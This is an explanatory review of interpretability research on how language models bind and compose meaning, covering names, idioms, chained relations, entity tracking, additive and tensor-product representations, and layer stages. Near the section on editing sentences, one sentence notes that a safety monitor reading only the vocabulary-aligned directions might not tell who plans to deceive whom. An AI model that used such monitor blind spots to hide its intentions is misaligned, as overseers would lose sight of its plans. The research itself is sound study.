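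The same study found no early site in LLaVA models, which feed images into an existing language model, when a picture replaced the name. So a model may store facts about a landmark and still fail to gather them when the landmark is presented in another form. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found the early site at the last token of the name in all four models it examined. Models of this type fill in masked tokens and generally attend in both directions, so the causal mask may not be the only reason facts collect there.

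The last token of a name does not necessarily hold the complete name. The 2025 study *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* tested this by training a model to write out a name from that token's vector alone. The model recovered 65 per cent of names exactly, compared with 9 per cent of the three-token sequences used as a baseline. A name's frequency predicted success better than its number of tokens. However, a vector could support spelling out a name without supporting recall of facts about it, or the reverse.

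### Idioms as a test of the whole

Idioms are a test of whether a model represents the meaning of a whole phrase, because that meaning does not follow from the individual words. A model that only averaged word meanings would represent "a piece of cake" much like "a slice of cake" and not like "easy".

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied eight English idioms in Gemma 2 2B, a small 2024 model from Google. For each idiom, he compared a sentence containing it ("That was a piece of cake"), a sentence stating its plain meaning ("That was easy") and several sentences in which a similar word breaks the idiom ("That was a slice of cake"). By layer 4, the last-token vector of the idiom sentence had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to that of the plain sentence, while the broken versions stayed below 0.45.

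To find the connections responsible, Gomes then replaced individual inputs and outputs of attention heads with their values from a broken version, and kept those whose replacement changed the similarity to the plain sentence by more than a small threshold. The table gives the resulting loss of similarity for the most important heads.

| Idiom | Layer 2, head 0 | Strongest other head |
|---|---|---|
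| kicked the bucket | 0.20 | 0.14 (layer 1, head 5) |
| hit the sack | 0.15 | 0.02 (layer 1, head 3) |
| under the weather | 0.14 | 0.16 (layer 1, head 2) |
| pulling your leg | 0.11 | 0.03 (layer 1, heads 2 and 3) |
| missed the boat | 0.09 | 0.03 (layer 1, head 2, and layer 4, head 2) |
| faced the music | 0.09 | 0.09 (layer 1, head 3) |
| a piece of cake | Under 0.01 | 0.15 (layer 1, head 5) |
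| rocket science | Under 0.01 | 0.03 (layer 1, head 2) |

For "a piece of cake", the loss from one head is about as large as the idiom's lead over its broken versions. For "rocket science", no head has much effect, so the circuit explains little. A few heads recur across idioms, so Gomes calls them idiom heads.

The name may overstate how specialized these heads are. Gomes looked for a general signal that marks words as part of an idiom and did not find one. In head 0 of layer 2, the query at "bucket" matched the key at "kicked" with a score of 72, but its score with "missed" was only 10. Each idiom has its own match between words, similar to the one between "sap" and "iens" that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2. The match can also occur outside the idiom. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average score with "kicked" was still 66. He did not test ordinary phrases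 such as "opened the window", so these heads may simply gather words that often occur together.

Gomes also describes an effect he calls augmented reception, in which early processing makes the words of an idiom more receptive to each other in later layers. In "a piece of cake", earlier layers alter the vector at "cake" and therefore the query that a head in layer 2 computes from it, so the head attends more to "piece" than it would to "slice". The effect is small in this example, where the head contributes only 0.02 to the idiom's similarity. Small words can contribute in this way too. Changing "the" to "a" or "this" in "kicked the bucket" alters the queries of two heads that attend strongly to "kicked".

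Most attention between the words of an idiom takes place in layers 0 to 2, nearly always at the last word, and the figurative meaning emerges in layers 3 to 5. This resembles the way models rebuild split words. But Gomes deliberately left out operations within a single position, including the MLPs, so his circuits show how information about "piece" reaches "cake" but not how the model turns the two into "easy". His measure also depends on one paraphrase per idiom and on thresholds he chose partly by judgement. He notes that Oh and colleagues found "idiomatic heads" in another model, Llama 3.2 1B, with a different method.

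### Applying one relation after another

To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a model can first identify Martin Scorsese and then recall the year 1942. It could instead use a learned direct association between the film and the year. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested which of these happens in 18 tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)). In this example, *x* is the film, *f* finds its director and *g* finds a person's birth year. Other tasks took the antonym of a word and translated it, or added 10 to a number and doubled the result. The prompts gave ten examples of inputs and answers but did not name the relations.

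Models often failed to chain two steps that they could do separately. Across four tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed in 72 per cent of the cases where it could do each step alone. The largest, with 405 billion, failed in 39 per cent, no better than the 70-billion version. Reasoning before answering helped. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, failed in 18 per cent of such cases, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o, which does not reason first.

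Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer in each layer, in the cases that Llama 3 3B got right. When the model turned "bogus" into the Spanish "auténtico", the English antonym "authentic" appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it went from a film to the director's birth year, the director's name did not appear. Even similar tasks could leave different traces, as did two arithmetic tasks that differed only in whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling. In 82 per cent of individual cases, the model showed either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none.

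The best predictor was the geometry of the vocabulary. For each task, the researchers measured how well a single shift *t* leads from the embedding of the input to the unembedding vector of the answer:

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t$$

Here *e* is the average embedding of the input's tokens, *u* is the vector for the first token of the answer, and *t* is the same for every input in the task. Tasks that fit this formula better showed weaker traces of an intermediate answer. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct cases, the quality of the fit accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the strength of the trace (*r*² = 0.65), and the values for four other models were between 0.61 and 0.75. This suggests that a model goes directly from input to answer when training has already arranged the two to fit the formula, and works through the steps when it has not.

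Twelve tasks is a small sample, and the correlation dropped to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the vectors by another method. Birth years are also similar to each other, so one shift might fit them all fairly well without containing information about particular films. The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer that the model represents in a form unlike the vocabulary.

Patching gave some support to the distinction. The researchers took a vector from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. The original Spanish answer lost most of its score, and the Spanish translation of the German run's antonym gained about a fifth as much. Neither run would normally give that word as its answer, so the vector must have carried the antonym in a form that the second run could translate. The effect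 was smaller for tasks about companies and their products. Patching generally had less effect when no intermediate answer was visible.

The intermediate answer also appeared in many cases that the model got wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that two earlier studies named both relations in the prompt. Asking for "the mother of the singer" of a song may make the model more likely to find the singer first.

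### Keeping track of who has what

When a text introduces two strangers and mentions what each has ordered, the model has to bind each order to the right person. Researchers on neural networks have debated this problem since the 1980s. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B does this in short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Their account runs as follows:

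1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" carry markers of order, which identify them as the second character and the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of both markers, along with one that identifies it as the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their markers also reach the last token. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves the marker for the second drink.
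4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this marker to look up the word "coffee" itself.

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The best evidence for it comes from a patching experiment. They wrote a second story with new drinks and the characters in reverse order, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one. The model answered "tea" when they copied the vector after layer 56. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. At those layers, the vector must have held a drink's place in the order rather than its name.

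The main experiments used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, each with only two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is not enough when the list gets longer. In a simple version of their test, the original text tells the model that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last-token vector from the second text into the original, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. Each possible mechanism then predicts a different result:

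| Mechanism | What the copied vector carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair in the list" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The item that goes with Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

All three mechanisms occur. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where it often led the model to a neighbouring group. The other two gave a sharper signal there.

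The causal mask explains why a model might need something as roundabout as the reflexive mechanism. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model cannot search for a name that carries information about tea, because "Tim" comes before "tea" and its vector never receives that information. But the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". The experiments fit this explanation, since the reflexive mechanism was strongest when the answer came first in its group and the lexical one when it came last.

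To confirm that the copied vector contained a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which the original text never mentions. The model stopped giving the answer from the second text, as expected if the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

They combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts the score of the item in group *i*:

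$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

The positional term is a bell curve around the group *i*<sub>P</sub> and is wider for groups in the middle of the list. The other two terms add weight only to the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. For Gemma 2 2B on one task, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A purely positional formula scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

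The researchers found the mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though they tested only two on all ten tasks. It also persisted when they put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for the first half of the list. This may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

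A text can also change who has what. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found a small set of attention heads that carries such updates forward in Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, the information appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, but in Llama it appears mainly in the keys.

Even when a vector contains the necessary information, the model may not use it. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B consecutive descriptions of several characters. With a specially designed probe, they could read both the current character's trait and the previous one's from a single vector, in largely separate directions. For "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vectors at Bob's sentence also record that the previous character is tall. Replacing those vectors did not affect the model's answer about who is tall,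 but replacing the vectors at Alice's sentence did. The record of the previous character was useful for other questions, such as who came after Alice.

This predicts that models will make mistakes when a sentence requires one word to hold two bindings. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at saying who did what, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, usually succeeded even on the original pairs. Bogdan and Lindsey measured only accuracy for these two models, so it is unclear whether the models store both bindings on one word or avoid needing to.

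### Where a known answer is missing

A circuit that explains one version of a task may not explain another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, subject matter and complexity of four common test tasks and looked for a separate circuit for each version. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list reproduced 93 per cent of the model's performance on that item, but only 27 per cent on the eighth. This fits the finding that models rely on different binding mechanisms at different positions in a list.

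A circuit with a high score may also combine more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with binding problems, the standard method returned a single circuit that performed well on both. Most of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks. The same could happen unnoticed within any set of prompts that researchers treat as one task.

The prompts are narrow. *Legible Failures* (2026) pairs eight nouns at random with eight actions, uses only single-token words, and asks the model for one of the pairs after 64 random tokens. The binding task in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) has only two pairs. Random pairs prevent the model from answering from memory, and single tokens make the answer easy to score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use longer texts, but their filler sentences deliberately contain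 nothing for the model to keep track of.

Patching depends on this control because it needs two texts that differ in a known way, an answer that should change, and a position at which to make the swap. The three sentences about the mill, the school and the grocer provide none of these. If "closed" becomes "opened" in one sentence, the other two still describe a town in decline, and no particular next word shows that the model has recognized the theme. Arguments are hard to test for similar reasons, because a conclusion may depend on premises several paragraphs apart and can take many forms. None of these experiments on names, idioms, chained facts or binding includes an open-ended theme or argument.

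## Whether the vector of a whole can be predicted from its parts

Patching shows where composition happens but not what operation is used, so other researchers have looked for a formula that predicts the vector of a whole from the vectors of its parts. Plain addition comes surprisingly close for two-word combinations but fails for sentences, because it doesn't represent who does what to whom. A formula from around 1990 that ties each word to a role works far better for sentences, as long as the researchers supply the roles.

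### Adding up compound words

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions*, compared several formulas for predicting the vector *w* of an English compound, such as "bookstore" or "waterfall", from the vectors *u* and *v* of its two parts. They tested the formulas on 8,956 compounds, using vectors from embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector, usually for search. The table gives the average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors for three recent models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and for BERT, a 2018 Google model.

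| Formula | Predicted vector | Recent models | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | *u* + *v* | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Weighted addition | α*u* + β*v* | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Elementwise product | Each number in *u* times the matching number in *v* | −0.03 | −0.61 |
| Linear regression | *Au* + *Bv* | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Small neural network | A learned nonlinear function of *u* and *v* | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The weights α and β are single numbers, while *A* and *B* are matrices. Regression can therefore transform the first part of a compound differently from the second, which is necessary to distinguish "houseboat" from "boathouse". Addition gives those two the same vector, yet its average was within 0.1 of regression's. The neural network, which can learn more complicated functions, did worse than regression on the recent models. Addition's results also varied widely between models, reaching 0.85 for Google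 and Mistral but only 0.61 for OpenAI.

Addition worked even better on transparent phrases. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to get phrases like "red ball" and "metal papaya", and the cosines rose to between 0.70 and 0.92. In the Google and Mistral models, the vector of "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors of "red" and "ball" than to the vector of the paraphrase "ball is red-colored".

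### Why BERT's scores mislead

BERT has the highest cosines for addition in the table, but they are weak evidence that addition predicts its vectors well. If all of a model's vectors share one large component, two unrelated words could have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, although they differ in everything except the shared component, so almost any prediction in such a model would look accurate.

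Nagar and colleagues therefore also measured the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". They then calculated how much the cosines between predicted and real compounds differ from those of the random pairs, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Addition scored at least 0.82 for each of the recent models but only 0.29 for BERT. In BERT, a predicted compound is often no closer to the real one than two unrelated compounds are to each other.

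The comparison with random pairs is an easy test, however, because a formula can pass it by getting only the general subject right. A better test is whether the formula fits worse for compounds like "hotdog", whose meaning departs from their parts. Human raters had scored how well the parts of each compound predict its meaning. In the recent models, the cosines correlated only weakly with these scores (0.22 to 0.28), so the vectors only faintly reflect whether a compound's meaning follows from its parts. For BERT, the correlation was slightly negative.

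### Architecture or training

Nagar and colleagues generated 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise", to test whether the formulas work only for compounds in the models' training data. The formulas fitted the new compounds just as well. In the Mistral model, addition scored 0.86 on the invented compounds and 0.85 on the real ones, and regression scored 0.93 and 0.91. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training.

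The experiment shows that a model can combine parts it has never seen together, but it doesn't show that the architecture is responsible, because the model may have learned how to combine them from other words in its training data. To test the architecture's role, researchers would have to compare trained networks with untrained ones, or train the same architecture on different data. We would also expect a good fit for "zoodough", because a model that has never seen the word has little information about it besides its parts.

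BERT is also a transformer, so being a transformer cannot explain its poor results. Nagar and colleagues suggest that its attention in both directions may be the cause, but they also list its training objective, tokenizer and smaller size as possible causes. More recent evidence counts against the attention explanation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted a linear formula that explained over 90 per cent of the variance in the sentence vectors of ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. Their formula took account of word order, so the result does not test addition directly, but attention in both directions evidently does not prevent a regular geometry.

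### Sums of word pieces in six models

Models with similar architectures can also differ. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard studied 3,432 English words that appear in six models' vocabularies both as single tokens and as two pieces, such as "limit" and "li" plus "mit". They ran each model on the whole word and on each piece separately, then added the two pieces' vectors at every layer.

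A sum may have the right relation to other sums and still point in a different direction from the whole word. The researchers therefore looked for one orthogonal matrix *R* that brings all the sums as close as possible to their words:

$$R^* = \arg\min_{R\ \text{orthogonal}} \sum_i \lVert R(u_i + v_i) - w_i \rVert^2$$

An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the whole set of vectors, but it preserves every distance and angle between them. Peng and colleagues fitted it on 2,745 words. For the other 687, they checked how often the nearest whole-word vector to the rotated sum was the right one. Addition beat the elementwise product and the absolute difference in every model, but the models followed three patterns:

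| Models | Pieces run separately | Pieces run together |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | Close match through all layers | Similar, slightly closer |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good match that weakens in later layers | Better match in later layers |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate match in the embeddings, almost none after that | Close match in the middle layers |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the model read both pieces in sequence before the researchers added the pieces' vectors. The improvement in the Llama models is less informative than it looks, because once "mit" follows "li", detokenization may already have rebuilt the word at the second position. The sum would then match "limit" because one of its two terms already resembles that word's vector.

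In all the models, the sums matched the whole words better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words like "limit". One would expect this if addition captures some meaning as well as spelling. In the later layers of the Llama models, the sums no longer lined up with the whole words, but a simple classifier could still use them to distinguish the two kinds of word, scoring above 80 per cent where guessing gives about 56.

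The three patterns were almost the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions, so they must arise in the earlier training on large amounts of text. Peng and colleagues suspect the mixture of training data is responsible, because the architectures are so similar. They could not test this because most of the developers do not fully disclose their data.

### Why a sum cannot represent a sentence

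Suppose that "dog" has the vector (2, 1), "bites" has (0, 1) and "man" has (1, 3). Then

$$\text{dog} + \text{bites} + \text{man} = (3, 5) = \text{man} + \text{bites} + \text{dog}$$

Longer vectors would not help, since a sum is the same in any order. A model that stored only this sum would lose the information about who was bitten. Weighted addition can separate the two sentences, for example by counting the subject twice. But no fixed linear operation could then recover the subject alone, because a weight changes only how much each word contributes to the sum.

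This is the formal version of the binding problem, and it was central to a dispute about neural networks long before transformers. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "the dog bites the man" can also understand "the man bites the dog". They explained this by assuming that thoughts have parts, which the mind can rearrange like symbols in a formula. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this ability, so a network could learn one sentence without the other. In their view, any network that did have the ability would only be implementing a symbol system.

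Paul Smolensky responded with tensor product representations, which he introduced in 1987 and set out at length in 1990. They show how a single vector can contain a structure with parts. Each word, or filler, has a vector *f*, and each position it can occupy, or role, has a vector *r*. The tensor product of the two is a table containing every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. The representation of a whole sentence is the sum of these tables:

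$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

To work through the example, let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. For "dog bites man", this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

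and for "man bites dog" it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ, and each contains the whole sentence. Multiplying a matrix by the column (½, ½) gives the subject, which is (2, 1), or "dog", for the first matrix and (1, 3), or "man", for the second. Multiplying by (½, −½) gives the object. Smolensky called this operation unbinding. It is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

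The first column of both matrices is (3, 4), the sum of "dog" and "man". The second column changes sign when the two words swap places, so it encodes their order. When the role vectors share a component, the full representation includes the sum of the word vectors. This may help explain why addition can score well on compounds even if a model also represents order.

This method needs large tables. With word vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of 50, each sentence needs a table of 5,000 numbers. Exact unbinding also requires role vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are roles. In the basic scheme, each level of nesting multiplies the size by another 50. In "Ann said the dog bit the man", the whole inner clause is a filler, and binding its 5,000 numbers to a role produces 250,000. That is far more than the residual stream holds at one position, so a transformer would have to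 compress such tables and accept some interference.

### Fitting the formula to trained networks

Smolensky had shown that networks could represent structure in this way, but not that trained networks do. He is one of the authors of the largest test so far, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, builds an imitation of a network's vectors from role-filler pairs and checks whether the network still works with the imitation. It has four steps:

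1. Run the network on many inputs and record the vector *E* that it produces for each.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of the input.
3. Train a vector for each filler and each role, along with a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b*, so that the formula below comes as close as possible to *E*.
4. Give the network the imitation in place of its own vector on new inputs, and count how often the entire output is still correct.

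$$\hat{E} = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

Here "vec" writes the table out as one long list, and *W* compresses or stretches it to the size of the network's vectors. Since every step after the choice of role is linear in the filler, the formula can be rewritten with one matrix for each role:

$$\hat{E} = M_{\text{subject}}\, f_{\text{dog}} + M_{\text{object}}\, f_{\text{man}} + b$$

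Apart from the constant, this is the regression that Nagar and colleagues fitted to compounds, with "first part" and "second part" as the two roles. The main difference is that they used a model's own vectors for the parts, while DISCOVER learns the filler vectors that fit best.

McCoy and colleagues began with small networks that they had trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. These tasks require a network to store both the letters and their order. The researchers compared five role schemes:

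| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C |
|---|---|
| Left to right | Second |
| Right to left | Third from the end |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z |
| Bag of words | Present |

They tested four architectures, including a transformer that had to encode the whole list in its first vector. With bidirectional roles, the imitations kept an average of at least 97 per cent of outputs correct in all twelve combinations of architecture and task, and over 99 per cent in eleven. The bag of words failed where order matters, as it must, but worked reasonably well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, because the original order is irrelevant to that task.

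Having more adjustable numbers does not guarantee that the formula will do better. The scheme based on neighbours has 729 roles and did worse than the bidirectional one, which has 21. The formula is also restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, replacing Q with V in the first position must change the vector by exactly the same amount whatever the rest of the list contains.

Zhang and McCoy used this property to explain why vector analogies work. In small networks that process lists of digits, the vector for 2 1 7, minus the one for 3 1 0, plus the one for 3 5 0, is close to the one for 2 5 7. The formula predicts this because the middle digit changes from 1 to 5 in both pairs and everything else cancels out. In networks that copy or reverse six-digit lists, the nearest vector was the right one 99.2 per cent of the time.

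### What a full stop contains

Large language models do not produce a single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, which can contain information from every word before it. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B.

They first checked that this vector contains the sentence by training a separate small transformer to write out the preceding text from the vector alone. It always succeeded for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and usually above 50 per cent for longer sentences with varied grammar, counting only word-for-word matches.

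The researchers then replaced the real vectors with the imitations. When the imitations used the roles of subject, verb and object, the small transformer recovered every simple sentence. For lists, bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. For the complex sentences, they worked clearly better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers trained the small transformer to write out a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop seems to record mainly word order, from which a later component could still work out the grammar.

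In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the small transformer recovered 71 per cent of the complex sentences from their real vectors but 96 per cent from the imitations, even though it had trained only on real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow the formula imprecisely, and that the imitations remove the noise.

That is plausible, but DISCOVER builds the imitations from the actual words and positions in the sentence, so they can include words that the model's own vector has partly lost. The result is good evidence that the small transformer reads vectors of this form, but weaker evidence that the missing quarter of the sentences was ever in the real vectors.

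The formula may also miss some of what is in the vector, even when the output is correct. Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the variation in the vectors it explains, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90 per cent for three embedding models. For the vectors at the full stop in three language models, they report only that it explained over 60 per cent. The rest may be noise or information about the sentence that a simple list of words and roles leaves out.

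### Editing one part of a sentence

Like a probe, the small transformer cannot show that the language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b perform six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. They replaced the vectors at every layer for every input token that varied between prompts, and left the instructions and worked examples unchanged.

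The best role scheme treated each vector as a record of its own token and all earlier ones. For example, the vector at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain "spy" in the role of "the subject, as seen from the verb". With this scheme, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks. Schemes that limited each vector to its own token did worse, so the vectors evidently combine information from several words.

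The formula also makes it possible to change one part of a structure and leave the rest alone. In the list Q M Z, the edit

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - W(f_Z \otimes r_{\text{3rd}}) + W(f_U \otimes r_{\text{3rd}})$$

should give the network's vector for Q M U. Unlike in patching, the added vector comes from the fitted formula. In the small networks, such edits almost always worked. In GPT-OSS-20b, they worked 90 per cent of the time on average across 31 types of edit.

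Some edits kept a word but changed its grammatical role. For example, the researchers took "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The model then continued as if the economists were polite, and edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a relative clause worked 96 per cent of the time, even though one of the verbs then had to change from singular to plural. In a control experiment, edits that matched a word's position in the string but not its grammatical role usually failed.

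When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector at the word concerned, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to another role became much less reliable. Information about which words are present is therefore fairly local, while information about structure is spread over many positions. Similarly, in the binding experiments described earlier, the model copied a character's position in the story to the tokens for the drinks.

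*A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether particular parts of the vector encode people's roles in a sentence. The researchers varied the sentence construction, for example between active and passive, so that a person's role did not depend on the position of the name. In Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, linear probes on the full residual stream could tell almost perfectly who had acted and who had been acted on. The researchers then restricted the probes to the small part that the Jacobian lens reads, which consists of directions that on average make particular tokens more likely later. The probes' accuracy was close to chance, and lower than that of probes on a random part of the same size.

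The part of the vector that translates most directly into words thus behaves much like a plain sum of concepts. A safety monitor that read only this part might not distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model". But the separation was not complete, since removing the ten most active directions of this kind damaged binding in one of the three models, the larger Gemma.

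### Systematic pairs or separate entries

A network could pass many of these tests without combining fillers and roles. It might have an independent vector for "dog as subject" and another for "dog as object", and add such vectors together. With 50,000 words and 50 roles, it would need 2.5 million vectors, compared with 50,050 if it could combine any word with any role.

To distinguish the two possibilities, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs when they fitted the formula. For instance, the letter C never appeared in the third position. If the network stores separate entries, the formula cannot predict the withheld ones, and the leftover items can only be matched to the leftover positions at random. With *n* withheld pairs in one input, a random match is correct with probability 1/*n*!, or one in six for three pairs.

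The imitations did much better than this for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models, and for every task in GPT-OSS-20b except arithmetic, one of the six tested. As a check, the researchers built artificial networks that they knew stored separate entries, and the method failed on these, as it should.

This answers part of the challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn, because trained networks do form representations with reusable parts, although nobody designed them to. But the researchers withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER, and the language models' training data may have included all of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with how a mind handles combinations that are new to it. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object, and they suggest that a network may develop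 a regular code only for the combinations in its training data.

They also reject the idea that the networks simply implement a symbol system. They think the networks only approximate one, and they take the failed edits as a sign of this. But some of those edits could equally have failed because of an imperfect fit or a slightly wrong choice of roles, in which case we would learn little about the networks from those failures.

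### Where the roles come from

A good fit does not establish which roles a network uses. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that encodes only positions counted from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to know whether any formula of this type fits. They also note that several rival schemes for representing symbols as vectors are special cases of their formula, and that DISCOVER cannot distinguish between these schemes.

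More importantly, the researchers have to supply the roles. For GPT-OSS-20b, they wrote a separate parser for each task to label the words with roles, such as an adjective that modifies the object. They avoided words that the tokenizer splits, and all their tasks have exact rules. Soulos and colleagues used a more flexible version of the method, which finds roles automatically, on a small network in 2020, but nobody has yet applied it to open-ended text. It is hard to say what the fillers and roles would be in an idiom, or in the three sentences about the declining town.

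The method describes the finished vectors but not how a network produces them. *Attention as Binding* (2025) proposes that attention produces them, with keys acting as roles and values as fillers. On this account, binding is cleanest when the keys are nearly at right angles to each other and each head attends to only a few tokens.

The layer equation from the first section shows that a transformer would not need to calculate any tensor products. Suppose that one head puts all its weight on the subject and another puts all its weight on the object. Together they add

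$$x_{\text{subject}} W^{1}_{OV} + x_{\text{object}} W^{2}_{OV}$$

to the stream. This has the same form as the formula with one matrix per role. Two ordinary heads could therefore bind "dog" and "man" to their roles in a single layer, if they can find the subject and the object. In "The man was bitten by the dog", they would have to recognize the passive first. That step is itself a case of composition, and in the experiments on GPT-OSS-20b the researchers' parsers carried it out before the fitting began.

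## Where abstract concepts appear across the layers

Researchers have looked for the layer at which a model has worked out what a text is about, which a formula that fits finished vectors does not show. They have deleted layers one at a time and translated each layer's vectors into words. Abstract concepts become readable in the middle layers, but these methods reveal little about the early layers, where models put words together.

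### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested how much individual layers and their order matter by deleting single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapping neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy at predicting the next token in ordinary text. However, deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia models.

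In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did even less damage than deleting one. We would expect swaps to do severe damage if each layer composed one level of meaning from the finished result of the layer below. The residual stream may explain why they don't, since it still carries most of what a layer needs when the layer that normally precedes it runs afterwards.

Lad and colleagues proposed that models go through four stages:

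| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is indispensable, and early attention is local |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Probes and patches in other studies work well here, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
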